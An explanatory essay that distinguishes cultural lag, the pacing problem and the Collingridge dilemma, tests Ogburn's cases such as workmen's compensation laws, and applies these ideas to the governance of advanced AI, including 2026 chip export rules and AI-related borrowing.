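# Cultural lag, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma applied to advanced AI

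## What are cultural lag, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma?

Cultural lag, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are three accounts of why societies have trouble governing new technology. Cultural lag comes from American sociology of the 1920s. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. Lawyers and ethicists use the phrase "pacing problem", which took its present form in the 2000s and 2010s. Each account involves something arriving late, but they make different claims, and a case that supports one may be no evidence for another. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often treat them as one idea.

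### The accounts one by one

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn (1886–1959) developed the concept of cultural lag in his book *Social Change* (1922). Briggle and Mitcham describe it in their encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* as the "maladjustment" that follows when interdependent parts of a culture change at unequal rates. Ogburn used the term "material culture" for the physical things a society makes and uses, such as houses, factories, machines and goods. He used "adaptive culture" for the laws, customs, beliefs and institutions through which people adjust to their material conditions. When material conditions change, the old adaptive culture persists for a time, sometimes for decades, and that interval is the lag. A lag can occur without a new invention. In Ogburn's opening illustration, the American population and its industries grew and the forests shrank, but people kept cutting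 trees as freely as the first settlers had. He also didn't think that material culture always changes first. Briggle and Mitcham cite his example of India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion drove change in the rest of the culture. Ogburn's remedy for lags was quicker adjustment, and he thought they could conceivably accumulate until a society changed them wholesale in a revolution.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the case where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents the results of a "Pacing Project" funded by an ethics centre at the same university. In his own chapter,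 Marchant collects measures of exponential growth, in computing power and DNA sequencing among other things, and argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have meanwhile become slower. His remedies are mostly procedural: faster rule-making, periodic reviews, specialist courts, sunset clauses (which make a law expire unless legislators renew it), and rules that state principles rather than details. Others put more weight on "soft law", meaning codes, standards and programmes without direct legal force. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* recommends it for AI, while conceding that about two-thirds of the existing programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised.

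The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* (2025) treats some delay as normal, because rule-makers have to assess a technology before they can regulate it. It reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable". That is sensible, but it makes identifying a pacing problem partly a matter of judgement, since two people can agree on every date in a case and still disagree about whether the law was too slow.

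Collingridge was concerned with the order in which knowledge and control arrive. As Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains, he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: someone has to know about the harm, and it has to be possible to change the technology. Often at least one of them fails. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify any particular change. This half of the dilemma is the information horn. By the time the effects are plain, other technologies, investments and habits have come to depend on it, and control, in the sentence of Collingridge's that Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reproduce, "has become costly and slow". This half is the power horn, and the growth of dependence behind it is entrenchment. Collingridge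 had little faith in better forecasting. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can find and put right quickly and cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. (In AI safety the same word means something else, a system's readiness to accept correction.)

| Account | What changes first | What trails | Why it trails | Remedy in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural lag (Ogburn, 1922) | Usually material culture | The adaptive culture that depends on it | Habit, conflicting interests, attachment to old ways, a shortage of institutional inventions | Quicker adjustment of laws and customs |
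| Pacing problem (Marchant and colleagues, 2011) | Technology, at an accelerating rate | Law, regulation and ethical oversight | Legislatures, agencies and courts work slowly, and may be getting slower | Faster and more flexible rules, soft law |
| Collingridge dilemma (1980) | The technology, and then whatever comes to depend on it | Knowledge of its harms | Social effects show only once the technology is in wide use | Decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply |

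### Three different gaps

Ogburn describes a gap in adjustment, where two things that used to fit each other no longer do. Marchant describes a gap in speed. Collingridge describes a gap between knowledge and control, which tend not to be available at the same time.

The three concepts can be distinguished by considering a legislature that could pass a well-drafted law overnight. At least the legal half of the pacing problem would disappear. Cultural lag may well remain, because slowness is only one of the causes Ogburn listed. He also pointed out that a reform can serve one group at another's expense and that people grow attached to institutions for their own sake, so legislators who could act overnight might still choose not to act for years. The information horn of the Collingridge dilemma would also remain, because legislators who don't know what a technology will do would still lack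 that knowledge, and could make mistakes sooner.

Law can change much more slowly than technology and still suit it well. Telephones change every year and the basic law of fraud does not, but this mostly does no harm because a lie told to get someone's money is fraud on any device. Policy can also fall behind when conditions change slowly. Nothing about the American forests changed very fast, yet Ogburn estimated that forest policy was at least a quarter of a century late.

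### The motor car

The car is a recurring example in this literature, but it does not always illustrate the same idea. Ogburn used it for cultural lag. Cars came to travel much faster than horses or earlier cars, and, as Briggle and Mitcham retell it, the institutions and customs of road building took some time to adapt. The example suits his theory because a road is useful only in relation to what travels on it. It fits the Collingridge dilemma poorly. The problem was easy to notice, since drivers discovered it when they took old bends at the new speeds, and it could be fixed without getting rid of cars. Entrenchment probably even helped, because more motorists meant more people asking for better roads.

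Collingridge argued that in 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but could not have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on a non-renewable fuel. Later generations could see these problems but found the car very hard to change. The pacing problem does not explain why legislators failed to act on leaded petrol in 1908. They had no reason to think about it, so a legislature able to pass laws overnight would have done no better.

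Flink's *The Car Culture*, a history of the car in the United States, reports that Americans commonly called the car a necessity by 1907 and had registered 458,500 motor vehicles by 1910. That number is small compared with later registrations, but if people already thought they could not do without cars, the period in which change was easy may have been ending before Collingridge's example begins.

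Exhaust fumes in later decades are a different case. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts them among the risks that work through familiar physical mechanisms. The chemistry of exhaust is familiar even though the engine may be new. Regulators were still late, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The pacing problem fits this case well, because the risk could be understood and the rules trailed behind it. The strong reading of Collingridge's dilemma, which says late control is hopeless, fits badly, because few technologies have ever been as entrenched as the car was by then, and regulation did eventually catch up.

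Air pollution from cars has been described both as something nobody could have predicted and as something well understood. Both descriptions can be true because they concern different dates and different kinds of knowledge. Someone could know that an engine gives off fumes without foreseeing what many millions of engines would do to a city's air. Croy makes a related point about the electric car of 1990, which was in some sense a new technology, but whose consequences people could forecast far better than those of the petrol car in 1908. A particular effect of the motor car at a particular date may therefore be an example of one of the three accounts, but the motor car as a whole is not.

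### What goes missing when writers merge them

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a review of 130 studies of AI governance, merges the pacing problem with Collingridge's dilemma. It describes AI as advancing exponentially while oversight advances linearly. It calls this divergence the "classical pacing problem" and cites both Collingridge and Marchant for it. The next paragraph says that the lag "embodies" Collingridge's dilemma.

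Conflating the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma is somewhat understandable, because the two are related. Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the 2011 volume on the pacing problem, urges lawyers to follow a technology from early on, partly because technologies become "locked in", which is the power horn of the dilemma. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) define the two ideas separately and then connect them by saying that the pacing problem "compounds" the dilemma. If an agency needs five years to act on what it has learned, the technology has five more years to become entrenched.

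Treating the Collingridge dilemma as another name for the pacing problem hides a disagreement about remedies. Amin and colleagues want automated checks that run as fast as developers deploy their systems, and gates that halt a release when a model breaches a safety condition. These are good remedies for slow oversight, but a gate can test only for harms that somebody has already thought of, and Collingridge held that people lack this knowledge at the early stage. The scheme's first step is for developers to scan for future risks and assign them calibrated probabilities before training begins. Collingridge thought that such forecasting would not work. Other parts of the scheme, such as continuous monitoring and rapid rollback, are much closer to his own advice. He may have been wrong about forecasting, and AI may even help to show that he was.

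The works that Amin and colleagues cite for the dilemma include an article by Genus and Stirling, who complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge without engaging closely with his arguments.

The merged version tends to leave out Ogburn's question of whether a given rule fits the situation it is meant for. That question is hard to ask once the whole matter is treated as a race, because the obvious remedy is then to speed up the slower side. Ogburn warned that not every proposed reform is an improvement, and that a proposal for reform does not prove that there is a lag. Briggle and Mitcham go further. They deny that the slower part of a culture must always be the one to change, and point out that people can also slow a technology down or redirect it, which anyone who reads every delay as a failure to keep up has already ruled out.

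### The question for advanced AI

These ideas developed around examples such as forests, cars and nuclear power stations, which changed over years or decades. People adjusted to the changes afterwards, through committees, courts, elections and new habits. Ogburn expected material culture to change faster and faster, and Marchant gathered figures on technologies that were doing so. But in both their accounts, people did the adjusting at roughly the speed they always had.

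AI may upset this by speeding up both technical change and the decisions of its principals, the people, firms or states on whose behalf an AI system acts. A company could use AI to find a gap in a new regulation within hours of publication, and a ministry could use it to draft an amendment closing that gap by the evening.

The three accounts have different implications if AI accelerates both the technology and the people who direct it. If lawmakers and engineers speed up by the same factor, the technology changes no more than before while a law is being made, though it may still do more in each calendar year. Collingridge's gap could widen even then, because some harms take years to appear however fast people work, while a useful AI system might become indispensable in months. It is not obvious that the loyalties, customs and conflicts of interest behind Ogburn's gap can change any faster.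 What to expect from each account depends in part on how well it describes the slower technologies for which it was devised.

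## Did Ogburn show that culture lags behind technology?

Ogburn tested his hypothesis at length on only one case, the late arrival in the United States of laws to compensate workers for industrial accidents. He gave it more than twenty pages of *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). In the same part of the book, he studied forestry more briefly and listed six further examples "without an attempt at proof".

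### The hypothesis

A lag can open between any two parts of a culture that depend on each other. Ogburn's example is industry and education, since schools have to change when industry does. He set out to test the narrower claim that, in modern societies, material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture changes later.

Ogburn drew cultural lag as two parallel lines, one for material conditions and one for adaptive culture. Material conditions change at point *a*, adaptive culture changes at point *b*, and the distance between them is the lag. Besides a delay, the investigator has to show that the old rule suited the old conditions better than it suits the new ones, and that the new rule suits the new conditions better than the old rule does.

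Forestry shows how hard it is to place the two points, because facts about the forests don't settle which dates to use. Ogburn puts *a* at about 1875, when settlers had reached the Pacific and railways and factories were growing fast. He puts *b*, the turn from exploiting forests to conserving them, no earlier than 1904, which gives a lag of at least a quarter of a century. But he also writes that some conservation should probably have started early in the nineteenth century, which would make the lag a century long. He adds that many private owners in his own day were still cutting much as they always had, which would mean the lag had not ended.

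### The test case

A workmen's compensation law pays an injured worker according to the injury, without a lawsuit over who was at fault. Before such laws, an injured worker had to sue under the common law of negligence. Ogburn thought this tolerable while people farmed or made things by hand, because accidents were few. Machine industry multiplied the accidents, and employers could defend against the resulting suits by arguing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job by taking it, that his own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or that a fellow worker had caused it.

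In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured workers got nothing, not even their medical expenses. Insurers in the state paid out on about one reported injury in eight. When a worker did win, legal expenses took between a tenth and a half of the award.

Ogburn could date the end of this period, *b*, fairly well, and he put it at about 1915. No state had a compensation law in force before 1910. Maryland, Montana and New York passed early laws, but the courts struck them down. Laws were in force in five states by the beginning of 1912, in 22 by 1915 and in 40 by 1920.

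Point *a* was harder because nobody had counted industrial accidents in the nineteenth century, so Ogburn looked for when industry had grown large enough to need the laws. Railway mileage rose from about 9,000 in 1850 to about 53,000 in 1870, and by then a fifth of Americans lived in towns of more than 8,000 people. The 1870 census counted 3.5 million men in manufacturing, transport and trade. Around 1913, accidents killed roughly one man in a thousand in such work each year. At that rate, 3,500 men would have died in 1870, and 300,000 over the next forty years as the workforce grew. Accidents over those forty years would also have caused 9 million injuries that disabled a man for four weeks or more. Ogburn concluded that the need for compensation laws had arisen between 1850 and 1870, which makes the lag about half a century.

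The figure of 300,000 deaths is a projection, proportional to the assumed rate. If the true rate was half as high, 150,000 men died. Ogburn knew this, and thought the earlier rates might just as well have been higher. More seriously, the deaths do not determine *a*. His method makes them rise gradually with the workforce, so no year stands out as the one in which compensation fell due. He chose 1850–70 because by then the toll seemed too large to leave to the courts. But he also remarks that industry or the public could probably have borne the cost from the beginning, which would put *a* decades earlier.

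Ogburn's evidence that the courts failed injured workers is much better, but most of it comes from the years just before the new laws passed. It shows that the old law was a bad fit in the 1900s, and we can only infer that the same was true in 1870.

The law had also changed. The first cases to develop the employers' defences date from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, when American railways had fewer than 3,000 miles of track. So the doctrine that supposedly survived into the industrial age was partly a product of it. Judges adapted the law to industry fairly promptly, in a way that suited employers, so "lag" describes that change poorly. Some seventy years passed before legislators adapted the law to suit workers.

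Ogburn's comparison with other countries is more persuasive. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. Britain and France followed in the 1890s, and eighteen more countries, colonies and provinces did so between 1900 and 1910. Americans could therefore have read about the remedy for about thirty years before they adopted it, and Ogburn concludes that ignorance of it did not cause the delay. That is right for the years after 1884, but if the need arose between 1850 and 1870, the first fourteen to thirty-four years of the delay came before any country on his list had passed such a law.

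The comparison also measures how far American law trailed German law, which is slightly different from what Ogburn wanted to measure. Both countries had the machines, so the difference was due to something about the United States.

### Six causes of delay

Ogburn attributed much of the American delay to what he called the heterogeneity of society. Only workers at risk felt the need for compensation laws, but representatives of the whole population had to pass them. Such reforms cost money, which tends to come from wealthier people who expect nothing in return. He thought the laws would very probably have come sooner if everyone had been a worker liable to injury.

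He named five other causes. Some adjustments are delayed because nobody has invented them yet. American cities put up with an era of corruption while new ideas for governing them were scarce, and government by commission appeared almost by accident. Other adjustments are delayed by "mechanical obstacles", mostly scheduling and the number of people involved. Most state legislatures met only every two years. The managers of one subway tried to get passengers to board through the end doors and leave through the centre ones, but gave up partly because so many people would have had to change their habits.

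Institutions further from industrial technology also adapt more slowly. Corporations reorganise quickly when industry changes, city governments more slowly, and a general philosophy such as laissez-faire more slowly still. A custom may also lag because it is tied to something that has not changed. In Ogburn's example, the position of women depends both on industry and on relations between husbands, wives and children. If industry changes and those relations do not, they hold back change in women's position. Groups come to value some institutions so highly that they resist changing them at all. Ogburn mentions monogamy and the American constitution, and doubts that people feel quite the same about material objects.

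These causes are useful places to look for an explanation once someone has found a delay. Ogburn did not rank or weight them, so nobody could use them to predict how long a delay will last. Heterogeneity fits the theory less well than the other causes. When a reform helps one group at another's expense, the people resisting it may understand the new conditions perfectly well and still oppose the change, and more time will not necessarily change their minds.

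### The exception, and the theory in 1957

Ogburn allowed that adaptive culture could come first. People might work out an adaptation beforehand and apply it at about the time the material conditions change, though he wrote that this "presumes a very high degree of planning, prediction and control". He set the possibility aside in 1922, but by 1937 he was working on it. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) describes how he led a government study, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, of inventions likely to affect American life over the next 10 to 25 years. Because inventions took time to go from first development to full use, officials had time to study and plan. Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan had already estimated a related interval, from an invention's origin to its readiness for commerce, at a median of 33 years.

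That 33-year interval is easier to measure than a cultural lag. Dating an invention's origin takes some judgement, but nobody has to decide when it *ought* to have been ready for sale.

In 1957 Ogburn restated the theory more generally, saying that a lag occurs when one of two correlated parts of culture changes "before or in greater degree than the other", so that they fit together less well than they did. A lag can therefore occur even when both parts change at the same time, if one changes more. Richard and June Brinkman's *Cultural Lag: In the Tradition of Veblenian Economics* quotes him as saying that the leading part may be "technological, economic, ideological, or anything else".

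Because the theory is now so general, a case in which religious ideas change before the economy supports it just as well as a case in which machines change before the law. Evidence for the theory is therefore no longer evidence that culture lags behind technology. In one of Ogburn's examples from 1922, something other than technology had already changed first. The Hopi of Arizona lived on top of steep mesas, probably for defence, and were only beginning to move down about fifty years after the attacks had stopped. Their houses, which are material culture on Ogburn's own definition, lagged behind a change in the military situation.

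The later essay also gives examples of lags that accumulate, as Ogburn had expected in 1922. Whether lags accumulate depends on how many begin each year and how long each one lasts. If ten begin every year and each takes thirty years to close, about 300 are open at any time. If twenty begin every year, the backlog eventually grows to 600, but it stays at 300 if people also learn to adjust twice as fast. Ogburn estimated the length of a few lags but did not count how many were open, so he could not tell from his evidence whether the backlog was growing. The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan put the expectation more cautiously in a 1959 obituary, the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, writing that with rapid technical change, new lags will appear as old ones disappear.

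### The critics

In *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, the social psychologist Floyd Allport thought that Ogburn had treated lag "brilliantly and convincingly". But he objected that the book as a whole treats culture as a cause, when only people act, so its laws of culture describe change without explaining it. This is fair up to a point, since "the law lagged" does not name anybody. But Ogburn's longer account includes people, such as the judges who struck down the early compensation laws and the Missouri voters who repealed one by referendum. Several of his six causes also concern people's habits and interests, which is roughly the sort of explanation Allport wanted.

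Sociologists kept arguing about the concept. Godin lists half a dozen discussions of it between 1934 and 1952, and in 1945 Joseph Schneider still titled his *Cultural Lag: What Is It?* The most persistent complaint was that the concept was subjective. Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, argues that it stayed popular into the 1950s anyway because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. A lag stated in years looks like a measurement, but it also implies a need for reform.

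The example of the trade unions supports Alter's point. Ogburn suggests that unions organised by craft had fallen behind the big corporations and would have been stronger organised by industry. He limits this judgement to a "labor point of view". A mill owner who thought the unions already too strong would have seen no lag, or a lag in the opposite direction. Whether a rule fits its conditions depends on what the person judging it wants the rule to do.

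Ogburn partly conceded this, noting that adaptation is a matter of degree, that many changes are gradual, and that it is hard to say which part of an institution such as the family is adaptive. He also admitted that once people think of a better arrangement, the existing one will appear to lag, so a society could suddenly acquire a lag without any change in its technology. The theory therefore includes a view of progress, because the standard is the best arrangement anyone has thought of so far.

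*Recent Social Trends*, the 1933 government report whose research Ogburn directed, recommended slowing down changes that came too fast as well as speeding up those that lagged, so it would be unfair to conclude that he always wanted society to speed up to match its technology.

Osborne goes furthest in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finding the hypothesis unmeasurable, unfalsifiable and impossible to replicate. "Unmeasurable" seems too strong for the accident laws, because anyone can look up when the states passed them, and two researchers who agreed on how many deaths made such a law necessary would get similar lags. But Ogburn did not set such a threshold before he looked at the figures.

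Osborne's charge of biased selection is harder to answer. Ogburn says he will consider only cases in which adaptive culture does *not* change first. Such cases can show that lags occur, but not that they are the rule, however many he collects. To show that, he would have needed to list inventions without regard to what followed them, then count how often laws and customs changed before, with or after each invention.

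In an earlier article (1997), Brinkman and Brinkman address the related complaint that a theory with lags can fit almost any facts. They defend cultural lag as a theory about how parts of a culture relate to each other, which helps people identify social problems, anticipate new ones and look for policies. This is a reasonable defence of the theory's usefulness, but a theory can help people find problems and still be hard to disprove.

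### What survives

Ogburn's few pages on the property tax point to a better kind of evidence. American states taxed all property, on the theory that this was fair because nobody's property escaped. The system worked while people had little movable property and assessors could easily see it, but stocks and bonds were large in amount and hard to see. In Cincinnati the assessed value of land and buildings rose from $66 million to $144 million between 1866 and 1892, while that of personal property fell from $67 million to $45 million. By 1911 personal property accounted for 5 per cent of New York's state taxes. The economist Edwin Seligman, from whom Ogburn took the figures, believed that personal property was by then worth far more than real estate.

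Here the assessors' records show that the law missed its own aim by a growing margin, and nobody has to decide what a good tax would be to see this. People can still disagree about the factual question of how much of the gap came from new kinds of wealth and how much from lazy assessors.

The accident laws meet this standard less well, because the law of negligence never aimed to pay every injured worker. Ogburn can still point to a rule that left many injured people with nothing, and to a remedy in use abroad that Americans did not adopt for about thirty years. That delay was real and harmful, even if it is measured from a German statute instead of the arrival of a machine.

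Ogburn had no evidence of this quality for his general claim that adaptive culture usually trails material culture. He argued that inventions accumulate in a way that religion and the family do not, and that peoples tend to borrow their neighbours' tools before their ceremonies. He called his conclusion probable. The order of events is also open to dispute. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whom Brinkman and Brinkman quote, pointed out that technology may itself lag when the firms that control the patents hold it back.

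## Does technology change first and society follow?

Ogburn's hypothesis and the pacing problem both treat technology as the independent variable and laws and customs as the dependent variable. On this view, laws and customs change because technology has, while technology changes for other reasons. The University of Oxford's description of its Clarendon Law Lectures for 2025–26 sums up the view as "facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards", and then rejects it. Ogburn held only a moderate form of the view, since he conceded that non-material change can come first.

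Lynn White's account of the heavy plough is a good example of technology changing first and society following. The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991) retells it in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. Peasants who moved north from Italy in the early Middle Ages adopted a bigger plough for the wet, heavy soil they found there. It took eight oxen to pull, and few peasants owned that many, so they pooled their animals, merged their holdings into large open fields and let a village council decide when to plant. White thought that the medieval manor grew out of these arrangements.

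People who say that technology changes first and society follows may be making two separate claims. The first is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by an internal logic that society does not influence. The second is that norms take time to adjust after a technology changes. Graber (2021) remarks in *How the Law Learns in the Digital Society* that hardly any author openly defends determinism. But a theory of lag depends only on the second claim, which could be true even if determinism is false.

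### The bicycle

The sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, studied how the bicycle got its modern form. Cyclists of the 1880s saw several serious rival designs, including safer versions of the high-wheeler such as the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885), and manufacturers sold some of these commercially. The bicycle's history looks like a straight line from the penny-farthing to the low-wheeled machine with air tyres only in hindsight. Lawson's Bicyclette, which the straight-line history treats as an important step forward, was a commercial failure.

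Pinch and Bijker explain the outcome through "relevant social groups", each of which shares one understanding of what an artefact is. They hold that a design has a problem only if some group sees one. Sporting cyclists were one group. Women were another, because people thought they should not ride the high-wheeler at all. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on a Sunday. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

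The air tyre shows how such disagreements could end. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, but this did not persuade sporting cyclists or the general public. Then riders on air tyres proved so fast that their opponents needed a considerable head start, and soon every serious racer used them. Both groups had accepted the tyre as the answer to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. They did not have to judge bicycles by speed, and riding on a race track is very different from riding on an ordinary road.

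Pinch and Bijker's study is strong evidence against determinism, at least for bicycles. It does not refute cultural lag, because they explained how one design won but did not measure how long laws or manners took to adjust to it. It does make a lag harder to date, because Ogburn needed a point at which material conditions changed, and for the bicycle that could be the first high-wheeler, the first low-wheeler or the year the rivals disappeared. Some of the relevant customs were also already influencing the design. As Hughes summarises the study, women and elderly men had different problems from sporting cyclists, and manufacturers responded with different machines.

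Pinch and Bijker postponed the question of where each group's values come from. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique, draws on organisational sociology and political economy to describe the larger structures that shape design. These structures matter for lag too, because a group with money or legal power can get its problem solved first.

### Made together

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, goes further than saying that society influences design. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she uses her term "co-production" to mean that how people know the world is inseparable from how they choose to live in it, so knowledge, artefacts and social order develop together. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, she writes that law also takes part by shaping ideas of proof, ownership and acceptable risk.

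Clark Miller, a contributor to her book, applies the idea to climate. People had once understood climate as a collection of local weather problems. Satellite data and computer models of the atmosphere helped turn it into a single global system, while governments and scientists built institutions that claimed to speak about the whole planet. The idea of a global climate gave those institutions a reason to exist, and people in many countries would accept the new knowledge only from institutions with enough authority. Because the models and the institutions each helped make the other credible, it would be odd to ask how long the institutions took to catch up.

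Co-production mostly redescribes lag. Jasanoff calls it an "idiom", a way of interpreting complicated events, and says it should not be put forward as a theory with predictive power. She writes that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". Such an idiom cannot show that a thirty-year delay did not happen.

Mutual influence also doesn't rule out delay. Foxes eat rabbits, so each population affects the other, but the number of foxes can still peak after the number of rabbits. Law and technology could be related in the same way. However, co-production does call into question whether technology and society can be sorted into separate categories, which has to be done before anyone can measure a lag. Ogburn separated tools from institutions, but a climate model depends on agreed data standards and on scientists who trust one another's measurements, and it is hard to say which category those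 belong in.

### Momentum

Hughes's own work on electricity gives the critics their clearest example of law shaping machinery. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had one consolidated electricity system, supplied by a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which used 49 types of supply system and 10 frequencies. A Londoner's toaster, office lights and street lamps might each run on a different kind of electricity. Costs were high, and Londoners used little electricity.

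Hughes's explanation is a series of Acts of Parliament, beginning in 1882, that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities. British people valued these old institutions, which could not have controlled a system that crossed their borders. He finds no explanation in the engineering, because British physics was excellent, the university courses were comparable with those abroad, and the small stations were well designed.

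Someone who believes in cultural lag can claim this case too. British electrical engineers complained that medieval parish boundaries persisted even though electrical systems worked best on a much larger scale. So the same Acts shaped the technology and, in the engineers' view, failed to fit it. Councillors who wanted a supply they could regulate or buy might have said the law fitted well.

Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how such systems become harder to displace as they grow. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), an essay on his 1983 book *Networks of Power*, explains that once a technology is widely used, engineers have learned one way of doing things, manufacturers have built factories for its special parts, and investors and banks depend on its success. According to the review *Does Technology Drive History?*, Hughes later presented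 momentum as a middle position between determinism and social construction, in which social construction best explains young systems and determinism best explains mature ones.

Momentum therefore limits lag to part of a technology's life. Legislators help to shape a young system, as Parliament did in 1882, whether or not they mean to, but they mostly have to adapt to a mature one. This distinction is more useful than a general rule that technology leads, but Hughes gives no test for when a system has matured, and historians can see the change much more easily than the people living through it. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting argue in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that, even after maturing, large systems can go through all three of the changes named in the title.

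Another of Hughes's examples makes it hard to treat "technology" as a single thing that can be early or late. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and both changes disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns could also fire further by then, so a small compass error produced a larger miss. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and others had solved the problem with the gyrocompass, which doesn't rely on magnetism. Until then, the compass had lagged behind the rest of the ship for technical reasons, not because of law or custom.

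### Designs that settle political questions

The political theorist Langdon Winner argues in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986) that a design can itself be a political arrangement. His best-known example is the bridges over Robert Moses's parkways on Long Island, which he says Moses built low to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who used them. Later scholars have disputed this account, which relies on one biographer's evidence about Moses's motives.

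In his account of the mechanical tomato harvester, nobody seems to have planned the social effects. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s, along with tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. The harvester cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Agricultural research at American public universities had tended to favour large growers for decades, and the harvester continued that pattern.

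Winner also makes the stronger claim that a few technologies require a particular political order. His clearest example is the atom bomb, because any state that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it. Other technologies are only more compatible with one order than another. Supporters of solar power, for example, argued that it suited local democracy but didn't claim that it required democracy.

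Winner's argument limits the idea of lag, because designers and buyers may already have made the rules in what looks like a period without them. In rural California in the 1960s and 1970s, the tomato harvester settled who could afford to grow tomatoes, much as a law might have done, but without a vote. A sociologist following Ogburn might describe the same years as a time when institutions had not yet adjusted to the machine. Winner thinks people have the most choice when they first introduce a technique, and soon lose it as money and habits build up around the technique. This is close to Collingridge's idea of entrenchment.

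He also describes a lag in the opposite direction. In the 1970s, disabled Americans drew attention to the buses, buildings and pavements that shut them out of public life. Opinion about what justice required changed first, and designers and builders then began to alter these things to match.

But Winner's comparison between designs and laws can be taken too far. Graber gives the example of an electronic book whose software stops the reader from saving a private copy that copyright law allows. The reader cannot make the copy but has no duty to refrain from making it. If we call the software a norm, we can no longer say that it conflicts with the law, and finding such conflicts is part of what a theory of lag is supposed to do.

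### The defender's reply

Someone defending cultural lag can accept nearly all of this and reply that a norm can shape a technology's origin but still fail to fit its later effects. Public policy on agricultural research, for example, came before the harvester and helped to produce and shape it, but made no provision for the workers it displaced. Farm workers' representatives later sued the university for spending tax money on research that, they said, benefited a few private interests.

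The reply is good because where a technology came from and whether the rules suit it now are different questions. Social shaping and co-production are mainly answers to the first. But a defender of cultural lag has to give up the idea that technology is the independent variable and rely instead on something like Ogburn's broader 1957 restatement.

The concession also affects how people should respond to a lag. If machines arrived from outside society, people could only adjust the laws afterwards. But if public money and rules help determine which machines people build, Californians could have changed what their university researched, as well as compensating the workers later.

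### Two cases from 2026

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced computing in overseas data centres. The Chinese AI lab Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Moonshot expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, government policy would have slowed the technology, at least halving the rate at which one of China's leading labs releases major models.

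Moonshot's figure is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, and the chip rule is not the only cause of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have been tightening their defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says both measures have delayed models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also reports that Chinese developers can use distillation to build on American models, which could make the chip controls less effective.

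The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule as part of a clampdown on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on, so by that measure American regulators were late, as cultural lag would predict. They may still be able to set the pace from now on. Slower releases would also give Chinese regulators more time to examine each model, though the American rule was not designed for that purpose and they might not use the time.

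Borrowing, by contrast, makes AI harder to restrict. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. This debt is the financial part of Hughes's momentum. Companies that have borrowed to build data centres need income from them for years, and their lenders come to depend on that income too. A government that wanted to restrict the use of those data centres would face opposition from bondholders as well as from AI companies.

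Beliefs about technology can add to its momentum. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. An investor who thinks AI's spread is inevitable will lend more readily, and the loan pays for data centres that make the spread harder to stop.

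Debt can also end an expansion. If AI earns less than lenders expect, they may refuse to lend more, and the Bank was worried about such losses. The momentum is also stronger in some parts of AI than in others. A data centre can run many different models, so its debts give the owner a reason to keep it busy but much less reason to keep any particular model or testing method. Limits on total computing may therefore become expensive well before rules about how models behave.

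## Does the law fall behind new technology?

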